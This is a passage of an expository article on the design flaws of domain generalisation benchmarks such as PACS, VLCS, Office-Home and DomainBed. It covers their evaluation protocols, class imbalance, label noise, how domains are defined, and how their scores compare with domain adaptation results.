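# Design problems in benchmark suites for domain generalisation: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainBed and their successors

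## What a domain generalisation benchmark measures

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. Researchers call each source a domain. In image classification, a domain can be a style (photographs, sketches), a place (the pictures from one camera trap), or an older dataset whose images are framed in a particular way. The problem matters in practice because a classifier that works in the hospital or city its training data came from often fails in the next one. One cause is spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the standard example: if the cows in the training images mostly stand on pasture and the camels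 on desert sand, a model can end up labelling every animal on green grass a cow.

The designers of a domain generalisation benchmark collect images of the same classes in several domains. Its users train a model on all the domains but one and measure its accuracy on the one left out. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home are standard datasets for this, and DomainBed is a suite that puts them and others under one protocol. Papers in 2026 still compare new methods on them, but the meaning of a higher score is less settled. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether the gains reported in a neighbouring branch of the field, which combines video, sound and other signals, are real progress or artefacts of inconsistent testing.

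### The problem stated formally

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. Each domain $d$ has its own probability distribution $P^d$ over pairs $(x, y)$, and the dataset for that domain is a sample of $n_d$ independent draws from it. The training distribution is the mixture of the $m$ domains available for training. The test distribution, $P^{te}$, belongs to the domain nobody has seen. Given a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, the risk of a classifier $f$ on the unseen domain is its expected loss there:

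$$R^{te}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{te}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines domain generalisation as the search for the $f$ that minimises this risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

The difficulty is that there is no sample from $P^{te}$ to learn from. What anyone can compute is the average loss on the training examples, and the obvious thing to do is to pool all the training domains and minimise that:

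$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n_1 + \dots + n_m} \sum_{d=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\left(f(x_i^d), y_i^d\right)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It is ordinary supervised training, and it makes no use of the information about which image came from which domain. (Versions differ a little in the weighting. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced PACS, average the loss within each domain before averaging across domains, so that a small domain counts as much as a large one.)

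ERM is the baseline that specialised methods have to beat. Most of these methods add a term or step that uses the domain labels, which ERM ignores. CORAL, for instance, trains the network so that its internal features have the same mean and covariance in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains it to produce features for which a single linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. Each method assumes that something constant across the training domains will stay constant in the new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), the paper that introduced DomainBed, points out that nobody can test this assumption in advance, or ERM's assumption that training and test examples follow the same distribution.

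Domain adaptation is a related problem in which the learner also receives data from the target domain, usually without labels, whereas in domain generalisation it receives no target data.

The formula above has a single test domain in it, though people who deploy a classifier usually care about many. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual ways of writing the wider goal. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of all domains that could turn up, and $\mathbb{Q}$ a distribution over them. The average-case and worst-case problems are

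$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathbb{Q}}\, R^e(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f)$$

No method can solve the worst-case problem from a finite set of training domains without restricting how domains may differ. The average-case problem is more tractable, but a classifier with good average performance can still do poorly on large parts of $\mathcal{E}$. Eastwood and colleagues propose an intermediate goal of keeping the risk low with a chosen probability over domains, such as 90%, but the standard benchmarks report an average.

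### One run on PACS

PACS takes its name from its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Suppose an experimenter follows the DomainBed protocol, with sketch as the test domain and ERM as the method.

Training starts from a backbone, a network that has already learned to classify a much larger collection of images. DomainBed uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. The experimenter replaces its last layer with a new one for the seven PACS classes, shuffles the images in each domain, and splits them 80 to 20. The 80% portions of the photo, art and cartoon domains are the training data.

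Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of dropout. DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of them (the learning rate, for example, falls between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3.5}$) and trains a model with each. The experimenter then chooses among the 20 models using a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. In the most common variant, this set consists of the smaller parts of photo, art and cartoon, and the experimenter picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This is in-distribution accuracy, because the images come from the training domains. The chosen model then classifies the sketches, and the share it gets right is the out-of-distribution accuracy for this run.

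Next the roles rotate. Photo, art and sketch become the training domains and cartoon the test domain, and so on until each domain has had its turn. This is leave-one-domain-out testing. The final score is the plain mean, which *CrossFlowDG* (2026), a recent method paper, writes out for $N$ domains in essentially this form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{\setminus i}$$

where $A_{\setminus i}$ is the accuracy on domain $i$ after training on all the others. DomainBed repeats everything three times with new random choices, so one method on PACS costs 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 trained models when the validation images come from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's whole study, with fourteen methods and seven datasets, took 58,000.

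The table gives accuracies in per cent from the two papers just described. Li and colleagues ran ERM in 2017 with AlexNet. They also ran uDICA, an earlier method that looks for a subspace in which the domains differ as little as possible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM with ResNet-50, a newer and larger backbone than AlexNet. Still newer backbones have since achieved much higher accuracies than any in the table.

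| Test domain | ERM, AlexNet, 2017 | uDICA, 2017 | ERM, ResNet-50, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 87.7 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Art painting | 63.3 | 64.6 | 84.7 |
| Cartoon | 63.1 | 64.5 | 80.8 |
| Sketch | 54.1 | 51.1 | 79.3 |
| Average | 67.1 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Each row comes from a different trained model, with hyperparameters chosen separately for that test domain. The 85.5 is therefore the average result of applying one training procedure (method, backbone and way of choosing hyperparameters) four times, not the accuracy of any single classifier.

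The two 2017 columns also show that the average-case and worst-case goals can rank methods differently on real data. uDICA beats ERM by about a point on average but loses by three points on sketch, the worst domain for both. Li and colleagues attribute uDICA's good average mostly to the photo row, and they consider generalising to photos the least useful direction because photographs, unlike the other kinds of image, are plentiful.

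Scores on individual domains vary more than the average does. An earlier version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), reports the same baseline at 88.1 on art and 78.0 on cartoon, compared with 84.7 and 80.8 a year later. The average barely changed, from 85.7 to 85.5.

### The other datasets, and two meanings of "DomainBed"

VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes, and its four domains are the existing photo datasets VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Office-Home has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, and its domains are art, clipart, product and real.

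DomainBed is both a collection of such datasets and a software package. The first release bundled PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with four others: Terra Incognita (camera-trap photographs from four locations), DomainNet (586,575 images in six styles), and two artificial variants of the MNIST handwritten digits, one rotated and one coloured. It came with code for fourteen methods and three ways of choosing hyperparameters. The package has since grown to eleven datasets and more than thirty methods, according to ecosyste.ms' *DomainBed* page, a copy of the project's README.

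"Results on DomainBed" can mean that somebody ran the package's full protocol or only that they used some of its datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) stays close to the original protocol. It reserves 20% of each training domain for validation, uses three random seeds, and averages over the test domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also reports results on DomainBed, but uses the name for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. Its main comparison keeps the backbone frozen, whereas DomainBed's own protocol retrains the whole network. Freezing is defensible, and the paper justifies it as a way to hold the quality of the features equal across methods, but the resulting numbers do not belong in the same table as numbers from the original protocol.

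### From a score to a claim

People use these benchmarks to claim that method A generalises better than method B. To get from scores to that claim, they use the held-out domain as a stand-in for domains that nobody has collected. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) calls it a "proxy for the unseen target". The claim holds only if the difference in scores comes from the methods and nothing else in the recipe, and carries over to domains outside the benchmark.

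A method's reported advantage over ERM may shrink when both are tested under the same conditions, and its ranking may not carry over to other tasks. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave fourteen methods the same backbone, data and tuning, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point, although many of the original papers had reported larger gains. They cautioned that a statement like "algorithm X does not outperform ERM" holds only for a stated setting, and that readers must judge whether that setting matters. Dong and colleagues found that a method called MBCD was about five points ahead of ERM at recognising actions in kitchen videos from picture and sound, but came last of nine methods, slightly behind ERM, at diagnosing faults in electric motors. The two tasks also used different backbones, so the reversal is weak evidence about PACS in particular, but it shows that a method's ranking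 can change greatly from one task to another.

Several design choices affect what a benchmark score can show, starting with the choice of domains, which determines what "unseen" means. Li and colleagues thought photo-only benchmarks were too easy, so they built PACS, where testing on a new domain instead of a familiar one lowered performance by an average of 20.2%, compared with 10.0% on VLCS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether the harder test is realistic, since anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. The kind of difference between domains matters as much as its size. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious correlations, even though they are supposed to test for it. If so, a method could learn to ignore a spurious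 cue, such as the grass behind a cow, without scoring any higher on these benchmarks.

Benchmark scores also depend on the pretrained backbone, which the formal definition does not mention. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen many photographs, so "photo" is hardly an unseen domain for it. With photo as the PACS test domain and a fully retrained ResNet-18, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports nearly identical scores of 95.0 for its own method, 95.1 for ERM and 95.2 for IRM. Newer backbones have learned from web images that include sketches and cartoons. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that benchmark results have risen dramatically with such backbones, but that it remains unclear whether the methods themselves have improved.

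Differences in data handling and code can also change scores, independently of the method. Li and colleagues split the PACS training domains 9 to 1 and tested on every image of the left-out domain; DomainBed splits 80 to 20 at random and tests on the larger part. Choosing hyperparameters by test-domain accuracy gives higher scores than choosing them without it, and older papers often did not say which they had done. The choice of network can outweigh every other factor. In the table above, ERM gains about 18 points between 2017 and 2021 without any new idea about domains, while the specialised method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside PACS improved on their ERM baseline by about two.

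The last step is to average the results over test images within a domain, then over domains, and often over datasets as well. This can hide more than low accuracy on the sketch domain. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a method for searching the test data of widely used benchmarks. The method finds coherent groups of images for which the usual pattern, that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution, does not hold.

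## Where the images, classes and domains come from

VLCS and PACS combine existing image collections and keep the classes those collections have in common. Terra Incognita comes from a wildlife-monitoring archive, and the two MNIST datasets come from an old set of handwritten digits. So people who collected the images for other purposes decided much of what each domain contains, including how large the objects are in the frame, how many examples each class has and what a label means.

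### How the designers built each dataset

VLCS grew out of research on dataset bias. A classifier trained on one photo collection often does worse on another, because their creators chose and framed the pictures differently. The benchmark keeps the five classes that its four collections share: bird, car, chair, dog and person. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) notes that Caltech101's pictures centre on a single object, while the other three collections show whole scenes. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) credits VLCS to a 2011 paper by Torralba and Efros, but *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) credits it to a 2013 paper by Fang and colleagues.

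Li and colleagues made PACS from the classes that four sources had in common. The photos come from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, and the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, two research collections of drawings. All the paintings and cartoons come from Google Images.

Office-Home began as a benchmark for domain adaptation. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* because they considered existing datasets too small for deep learning. Its product domain contains pictures with white backgrounds from vendors' websites, and its real domain contains ordinary camera photographs. The art domain is more mixed, and *On Minimum Discrepancy Estimation for Deep Domain Adaptation* (2019) lists sketches, paintings and ornamentation among its contents.

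Terra Incognita comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which started with 243,187 camera-trap images from 140 locations. A camera trap stays in one spot and fires when it senses heat or motion, so no photographer picks the subject and the background hardly changes. The paper uses 20 randomly chosen locations, all in the American Southwest, to keep the species the same while the surroundings vary. These locations provide 57,868 images in 15 animal classes, plus an "empty" label for false alarms. The paper trains on ten locations, validates on one and tests on the other nine. DomainBed uses only four of the locations, with ten classes and 24,788 images.

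DomainNet is by far the largest of the datasets, with 345 classes in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles ("quickdraw"), real photos and sketches.

In Rotated MNIST, each domain holds digits rotated by a fixed angle, from 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to all six angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this leaked test data, since a model would train on the same digits it was later tested on, so they divided all 70,000 digits among the six angles instead. In Colored MNIST, every digit is red or blue and there are only two classes. The digit's shape predicts the label equally well in every domain (a correlation of 0.75), but the correlation between colour and label varies (0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in the first version of the DomainBed paper), so a classifier that relies on colour will do well in one domain and badly in another.

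The table shows what each domain contains. Chen and Seghouane (2026) published the counts for the first four datasets in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, partly to clear up inconsistent figures in earlier papers. The totals for the last three are from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The last column follows from the counts.

| Dataset (classes) | Domain | Images | Smallest class | Largest class | Largest class, share of domain |
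|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (7) | Art painting | 2,048 | 184 (guitar) | 449 (person) | 22% |
| | Cartoon | 2,344 | 135 (guitar) | 457 (elephant) | 19% |
| | Photo | 1,670 | 182 (giraffe) | 432 (person) | 26% |
| | Sketch | 3,929 | 80 (house) | 816 (horse) | 21% |
| VLCS (5) | Caltech101 | 1,415 | 67 (dog) | 870 (person) | 61% |
| | LabelMe | 2,656 | 42 (dog) | 1,237 (person) | 47% |
| | SUN09 | 3,282 | 20 (bird) | 1,264 (person) | 39% |
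| | VOC2007 | 3,376 | 330 (bird) | 1,499 (person) | 44% |
| Office-Home (65) | Art | 2,427 | 15 (drill) | 99 (bottle) | 4% |
| | Clipart | 4,365 | 39 (toothbrush) | 99 (scissors) | 2% |
| | Product | 4,439 | 38 (post-it notes) | 99 (scissors) | 2% |
| | Real | 4,357 | 23 (marker) | 99 (candles) | 2% |
| Terra Incognita (10) | L100 | 4,879 | 12 (coyote) | 2,552 (raccoon) | 52% |
| | L38 | 9,767 | 3 (bird) | 4,500 (opossum) | 46% |
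| | L43 | 4,020 | 3 (cat) | 1,104 (bobcat) | 27% |
| | L46 | 6,122 | 14 (squirrel) | 1,464 (raccoon) | 24% |
| DomainNet (345) | six styles | 586,575 in total | | | |
| Rotated MNIST (10) | six angles | 70,000 in total | | | |
| Colored MNIST (2) | three colour rules | 70,000 in total | | | |

### Few classes, in unequal proportions

Intersecting collections throws most of the classes away. Caltech256 has 256 categories, as its name suggests, and PACS keeps seven. Those seven are also easy to tell apart, since it takes no fine detail to distinguish a guitar from a giraffe. Office-Home has far more classes, but each is thin: about 60 images per class and domain on average, and only 37 in the art domain. (The largest class has exactly 99 images in all four domains, which looks like a cap on the collecting.)

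Class proportions also vary between domains. Houses make up 2% of the PACS sketches but at least 11% of the photos. Birds make up 10% of VOC2007 and 0.6% of SUN09. DomainBed tests on 80% of each domain, so its SUN09 test set contains 16 birds. A model that misclassifies all of them loses about half a percentage point of accuracy on that domain.

This matters because a classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. When SUN09 is the test domain, 48% of the training images are labelled "person", compared with 39% of the test images. A method that predicts "person" slightly less often can therefore gain accuracy without having learned anything about how the scenes differ. Unequal proportions are also a problem for methods like CORAL that match feature means across domains. If people make up 61% of one domain and 39% of another, and the features separate people from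 everything else, the two means should differ, and forcing them to match can make the classes harder to tell apart.

Terra Incognita is the extreme case. A program that answered "opossum" to every picture from L38 would score 46%, and one that always answered "raccoon" would score 52% on L100. ERM, run with ResNet-50 under the DomainBed protocol, scored lower, with 42.1% on L38 and 49.8% on L100. The comparison slightly favours the constant answers, because they are chosen using the most common animal at the test location, and ERM is trained without data from that location. Newer training methods do exceed the constant answers. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports 56.9% on L38 and 65.5% on L100 with the same kind of network, using a technique that randomly swaps most of the network's weights for their pretrained values at each training step. About half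 of the score at either location still depends on how a model classifies one species.

Beery and colleagues considered whether a different mix of species could explain why their classifiers made more errors at new locations. They thought it probably could not, because the overall mix was similar in the training and test locations. But they pooled nine test locations, each of which had what they call a "different and peculiar distribution". DomainBed tests on one location at a time, so these differences no longer average out.

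### Wrong labels and unclear images

Published error rates for the labels of PACS, VLCS and Office-Home are hard to find, but the labels may still contain errors. Colored MNIST is the one dataset where the label noise is known, because it is deliberate. If the 0.75 is the share of digits whose label matches their shape, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and a classifier that uses only shape cannot be expected to exceed 75% accuracy.

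The labels in Terra Incognita come from biologists who sorted the pictures by hand. A camera trap takes a burst of up to five frames, about one per second. When a frame is too dark or blurred to classify, the biologists identify the animal in a clearer frame from the same burst and follow it to the unclear one. A frame can therefore have a correct label that nobody could work out from that frame alone. Beery and colleagues then had between three and ten online workers draw boxes around the animals in each image, but they told the workers which species to look for, so this step did not independently check the species labels.

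The classifier in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" got 41.0% of single frames wrong at new locations. Using the most confident frame's prediction for its whole burst cut the error to 34.5%, and counting a burst as correct if any frame in it was correct cut it to 28.7%. The last figure is generous, since one lucky guess is enough, but the drop suggests that a fair number of frames are unreadable on their own. Cropping the picture to the animal helped even more, reducing the single-frame error to 19.6%. DomainBed gives the network the full picture, scaled from 1024 × 747 pixels to 224 × 224, so an animal 50 pixels wide ends up about 11 pixels wide.

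Some VLCS images probably have more than one right answer. A street scene can contain a car and two pedestrians, but the benchmark accepts only one label. Scores on LabelMe are consistent with this problem. Li and colleagues got 62.1% there in 2017 by retraining AlexNet on the other three collections, and the best of Chen and Seghouane's models, with a far newer backbone, gets 67.9%. The PACS average rose from 67.1% to 92.9% between the same two systems. However, accuracy on LabelMe could also level off like this if it simply differed a lot from the other collections, and we can't tell from the score on an unseen domain which explanation is right.

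Training and testing within the same collection helps show how many errors come from the change of domain. Li and colleagues did this to calculate their average drop of 10.0% on VLCS. If that means percentage points, their network would have scored about 82% with no change of domain, compared with 72% across domains. More than half of its cross-domain errors would then have had some other cause, such as unclear labels, hard pictures, too little training data or the limits of a 2017 network. The cause of errors is also uncertain for DomainNet's quickdraw doodles. ERM classified 12.8% of them correctly in 2020, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues reached only about 16.5% even by averaging 18 newer models.

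It can also be unclear which domain an image belongs to. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses a classifier to sort web and ImageNet-style images into natural pictures, renditions (such as drawings) and ambiguous cases. The "natural" images that the classifier labelled ambiguous included a sculpture, a large wooden ant, and a pencil drawing of an aeroplane with the artist's hand still in the frame. It is hard to call these labels mistakes. Anyone who sorts pictures into "photo" and "sketch", as PACS required, will run into similar cases.

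### Whether drawings and paintings are a realistic test

Li and colleagues argued that photo benchmarks were too easy, citing scores on VLCS. Their retrained AlexNet (plain ERM) averaged 72.0%, while the best earlier specialised method got 68.6%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards ERM, because the earlier methods worked on fixed features and could not retrain the network, but it suggests that better features had already achieved much of what domain generalisation methods were designed to achieve.

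Their other argument for going beyond photographs was that some kinds of image are scarce. Photographs are so plentiful that anyone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photo can collect examples of it, or collect a training set varied enough to cover every kind. But there may not be enough sketches, or works in a particular style of art, in existence to train on. A model then has to learn from photos and apply what it learned to these images.

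PACS does not support the scarcity argument well, because sketches are its largest domain, with 3,929 images, and photos its smallest, with 1,670. Two research groups had already collected large numbers of sketches, and PACS has 816 of horses alone. The argument is more convincing for the works of a single painter.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected that anyone who needs a cartoon classifier can label some cartoons, and suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more useful tasks. They also asked why a network trained only on photorealistic images should be expected to recognise cartoons. That question does not quite fit PACS, where a model tested on cartoons has also trained on paintings and sketches.

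In the PACS paper, training on the test domain's own images added about 20 points on average, roughly ten times what Li and colleagues' specialised method gained over ERM. Someone who can label images from the test domain would therefore do much better to label them than to rely on the method. The results don't show how small the labelled set can be, since the within-domain models trained on far more than a handful of images.

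Later results have weakened the claim that photo benchmarks are too easy. By 2021, ERM with a ResNet-50 was scoring 85.5 on PACS and only 77.5 on VLCS, so a visually dramatic shift need not be harder for a modern network. The lower score does not make VLCS the better benchmark, since unclear labels also reduce it. *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) still called PACS and Office-Home more challenging than VLCS because they include paintings and sketches. More recently, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues describe the shifts in VLCS as subtle and close to real life, and call Terra Incognita a realistic case in which generalisation is "indeed critical".

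PACS makes most sense as a stress test, which can show whether a classifier relies on photographic texture to recognise a horse. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a classifier that works at one hospital will work at another.

### Which methods a style benchmark favours

A researcher who knows that the test domain will differ from the training domains in style can vary the style of the training images so that the network stops relying on it. This can be done by changing the images' colours or by combining the style of one image with the content of another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this kind of data augmentation as feature removal, because the more a training image is altered in some respect, the less the network's predictions depend on that respect. If the alteration matches what differs between domains, accuracy on the unseen domain should rise.

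The domain names in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet make it almost obvious that the domains differ in style. These are three of the five natural-image datasets in DomainBed, so a method that helps only with style could still raise the overall average. For Rotated MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out training on extra rotations, because everyone knows in advance that the domains differ by rotation. They allow prior knowledge on the other datasets, whose domains arose naturally, and their standard training recipe, which they also use for ERM, includes random colour changes and turning one image in ten grey. It is hard to justify treating the datasets differently, because the labels "sketch" and "cartoon" reveal nearly as much about what changes as "45 degrees" does.

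The size of the advantage in practice is less clear. SagNet is a useful check because it was designed to make networks less dependent on style. The table shows SagNet's average accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points, from two sets of ResNet-50 runs that Chen and Seghouane list.

| Dataset | Domains differ in style? | SagNet minus ERM, DomainBed runs | SagNet minus ERM, Chen and Seghouane's runs |
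|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | yes | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Office-Home | yes | +1.6 | −2.3 |
| VLCS | no | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Terra Incognita | no | +2.5 | −1.3 |

If style benchmarks strongly favoured SagNet, its gains should be largest in the first two rows. In the DomainBed runs, however, its largest gain is on camera-trap photos. In Chen and Seghouane's runs, which used one training configuration for every method, SagNet scores below ERM in every row. One method is weak evidence, and SagNet might do better if it were tuned separately. Still, on these figures, the argument for a bias towards style methods is stronger than the measured evidence for it.

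### What counts as one domain

The datasets define domains differently. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but "generalises to a new domain" means something different each time. VLCS treats each photo collection as a separate domain, while PACS combines photos from three collections into a single "photo" domain. PACS separates sketches from paintings, but Office-Home puts both under art. DomainBed divides Terra Incognita into four domains, one per camera. *WildIng* (2026), which studies how a change of region affects wildlife classifiers, instead uses all of Terra Incognita to represent the American Southwest and a second dataset to represent the African savanna.

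Treating a whole collection as one domain also hides the variation inside it. Beery and colleagues encountered such variation when they set aside test images from their training locations. Splitting the images at a single date made the test harder, because vegetation and species change with the seasons, so they trained on even days and tested on odd ones. Even the images from a single camera therefore contained a seasonal domain shift. Methods that use domain labels cannot detect shifts like this, because every image from the camera has the same label.

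Image size also varies between collections, for reasons that have little to do with their subject. Venkateswara and colleagues list clipart images as small as 18 × 18 pixels and real photos as large as 6500 × 4900. DomainBed scales both to 224 × 224, which enlarges the smallest clipart about twelvefold in width and height and blurs it. A network may then learn some of that blur as a feature of clipart.

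### Three or four domains are a tiny sample

If a benchmark's test domains were a random sample of $N$ from some larger population, the uncertainty of the average accuracy would be roughly

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between domains. ERM's four scores on PACS in the 2021 DomainBed study have a standard deviation of about 8, so the standard error is about 4 points. The published uncertainty for the same average is ±0.2. That smaller figure covers only repeated runs on the same four domains, and it would stay small even if a fifth style came out at 50%.

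Comparisons between methods are less uncertain than this, because an easy domain is easy for both methods. But with only four domains, one can still account for most of the difference. SagNet's average lead of 0.8 points on PACS in the DomainBed runs comes from leads of 2.7 points on art and 0.7 on sketch, and a loss of 0.1 on each of the other two domains. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so each model trains on two.

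The formula also assumes random sampling, but Li and colleagues wanted domains as distinct from each other as possible. It is also unclear what the population would be. Even if it were all styles of picture, it is unclear how they should be weighted. Terra Incognita is the exception, since Beery and colleagues drew their locations at random from a known set of cameras. DomainBed loses most of that advantage by cutting the 20 locations to four.

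Rotated MNIST shows why the position of the test domain matters as well as the number of domains. Its domains are rotation angles from 0 to 75 degrees. When one of the four middle angles is left out, the model has trained on angles to either side of it, and ERM scores about 99%. When the angle left out is at either end of the range, the model has to extrapolate, and accuracy drops to 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75. Natural images have no such scale. Li and colleagues found sketch to be the most different of the four PACS domains, but nobody can say whether a cartoon lies between a painting and a sketch or beyond them.

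## Datasets shared with domain adaptation research

Office-Home and DomainNet come from domain adaptation research, and both adaptation and generalisation papers still use them. Adaptation methods train on unlabelled images from the target domain, so an adaptation paper can train on the same clipart images that a generalisation paper treats as unseen. Researchers have been publishing scores on Office-Home's clipart images since 2017.

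### Which field each dataset came from

The oldest shared dataset, Office (2010), has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam photos, and higher-quality DSLR photos. Office-Caltech (2012) adds a fourth domain from a Caltech photo collection but has only ten classes and 2,533 images. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that numerous adaptation papers had used these two datasets. Li and colleagues had listed the same two, along with VLCS, as the most popular benchmarks for domain generalisation.

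Office and Office-Caltech became too easy. By 2018 adaptation methods were reaching about 90% accuracy on Office, and Peng and colleagues' method got 96.4% on Office-Caltech. One reason is that two of the domains, the webcam and DSLR photos, barely differ. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) trained a network on the webcam photos, and it got 98.1% on the DSLR photos without any adaptation.

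Venkateswara and colleagues offered Office-Home as a larger replacement, and Peng and colleagues built DomainNet to test adaptation from several labelled domains at once. In *Discovering Spatial Relationships by Transformers for Domain Generalization*, Kang and Nandakumar (2021) describe Office-Home as an adaptation dataset that generalisation researchers took up later. The earliest generalisation paper they cite as using it is from 2018.

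Li and colleagues made PACS for generalisation, and a year later Peng and colleagues included it in a table of notable datasets for evaluating adaptation. VLCS appears in work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to unlabelled test images. Neither seems as standard in adaptation as Office-Home. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test on what they call four common benchmarks: Office, Office-Home, part of DomainNet, and VisDA, which goes from computer-generated images to real ones.

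Adaptation researchers use a subset of DomainNet with 126 of the 345 classes and four of the six styles. They created it after finding severe label noise in the full dataset. DomainBed uses the full dataset, so "accuracy on DomainNet" can refer to two quite different tests.

### Two ways to run Office-Home

In the adaptation protocol, a method learns from one labelled domain and classifies images from another. Four domains give 4 × 3 = 12 such transfers, including art to clipart and clipart to art. Venkateswara and colleagues train on all the labelled source images and all the unlabelled target images, then report accuracy on the target. The table compares this with DomainBed's protocol, using image counts calculated from the sizes of the four domains.

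| | Adaptation | Generalisation (DomainBed) |
|---|---|---|
| Source–target combinations | 12 | 4 |
| Labelled training domains | 1 | 3 |
| Labelled training images, on average | 3,897 | 9,353 |
| Target images in training | all, without labels | none |
| Images in the test | the same target images | a random 80% of the target domain |

Write $A_{s \to t}$ for the accuracy on target $t$ after adapting from source $s$, and $A_{\setminus t}$, as before, for the leave-one-domain-out accuracy on $t$. The two averages are

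$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t}\sum_{s \neq t} A_{s \to t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{4}\sum_{t} A_{\setminus t}$$

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation papers would both call their result "average accuracy on Office-Home", and both averages give each target domain a quarter of the weight. But the adaptation method has less than half the labelled data, while the generalisation method trains without any target data. These differences affect the score in opposite directions, so no simple correction converts one number into the other.

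Published results show how misleading a direct comparison can be. All the figures below are Office-Home averages with a ResNet-50. DANN trains a second network to guess which domain an image's features came from, and trains the main network to make that guess fail. The MMD method tries to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two domains' features. The first column of numbers is from *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Zhang and Harada, 2019), and the last gives the results with training-domain validation from the first version of the DomainBed paper.

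| Method | Adaptation, Zhang and Harada | Adaptation, Musgrave and colleagues | Generalisation, DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment (source-only or ERM) | 46.1 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
| CORAL | – | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| MMD | – | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| DANN | 57.6 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

Comparing the first and last columns would suggest that DANN scores eight points higher without access to the target domain. In Musgrave and colleagues' runs, the two DANN scores are nearly equal, but that comparison is just as uninformative.

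The first row shows that comparisons within adaptation also need care. Both of its adaptation figures come from a ResNet-50 trained on one domain and tested on another without any adaptation, over the same 12 transfers, yet they differ by 16.5 points. Tang and colleagues report 59.2 for the same setup. Musgrave and colleagues average over classes instead of images and test on held-out target images, but by their own figures these choices change an Office-Home average by only about a point. Most of the gap presumably comes from the training recipe and the pretrained weights.

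With clipart as the target, the three single-source models in Musgrave and colleagues' study average 43.3, while DomainBed's ERM, trained on three sources, gets 53.4. This is about what one would expect from more varied training data. With art as the target, however, Musgrave and colleagues' model trained only on real photos gets 69.5, while ERM, trained on real photos, clipart and product pictures, gets 62.7. The additional pictures are unlikely to have done that much harm, so the training recipes probably differ enough to outweigh the effect of the protocol.

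The highest recent adaptation scores are even less comparable to DomainBed scores. Tang and colleagues reach 84.5 on the 12 transfers, but their method learns from both the target images and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web.

### What alignment methods lose without the target

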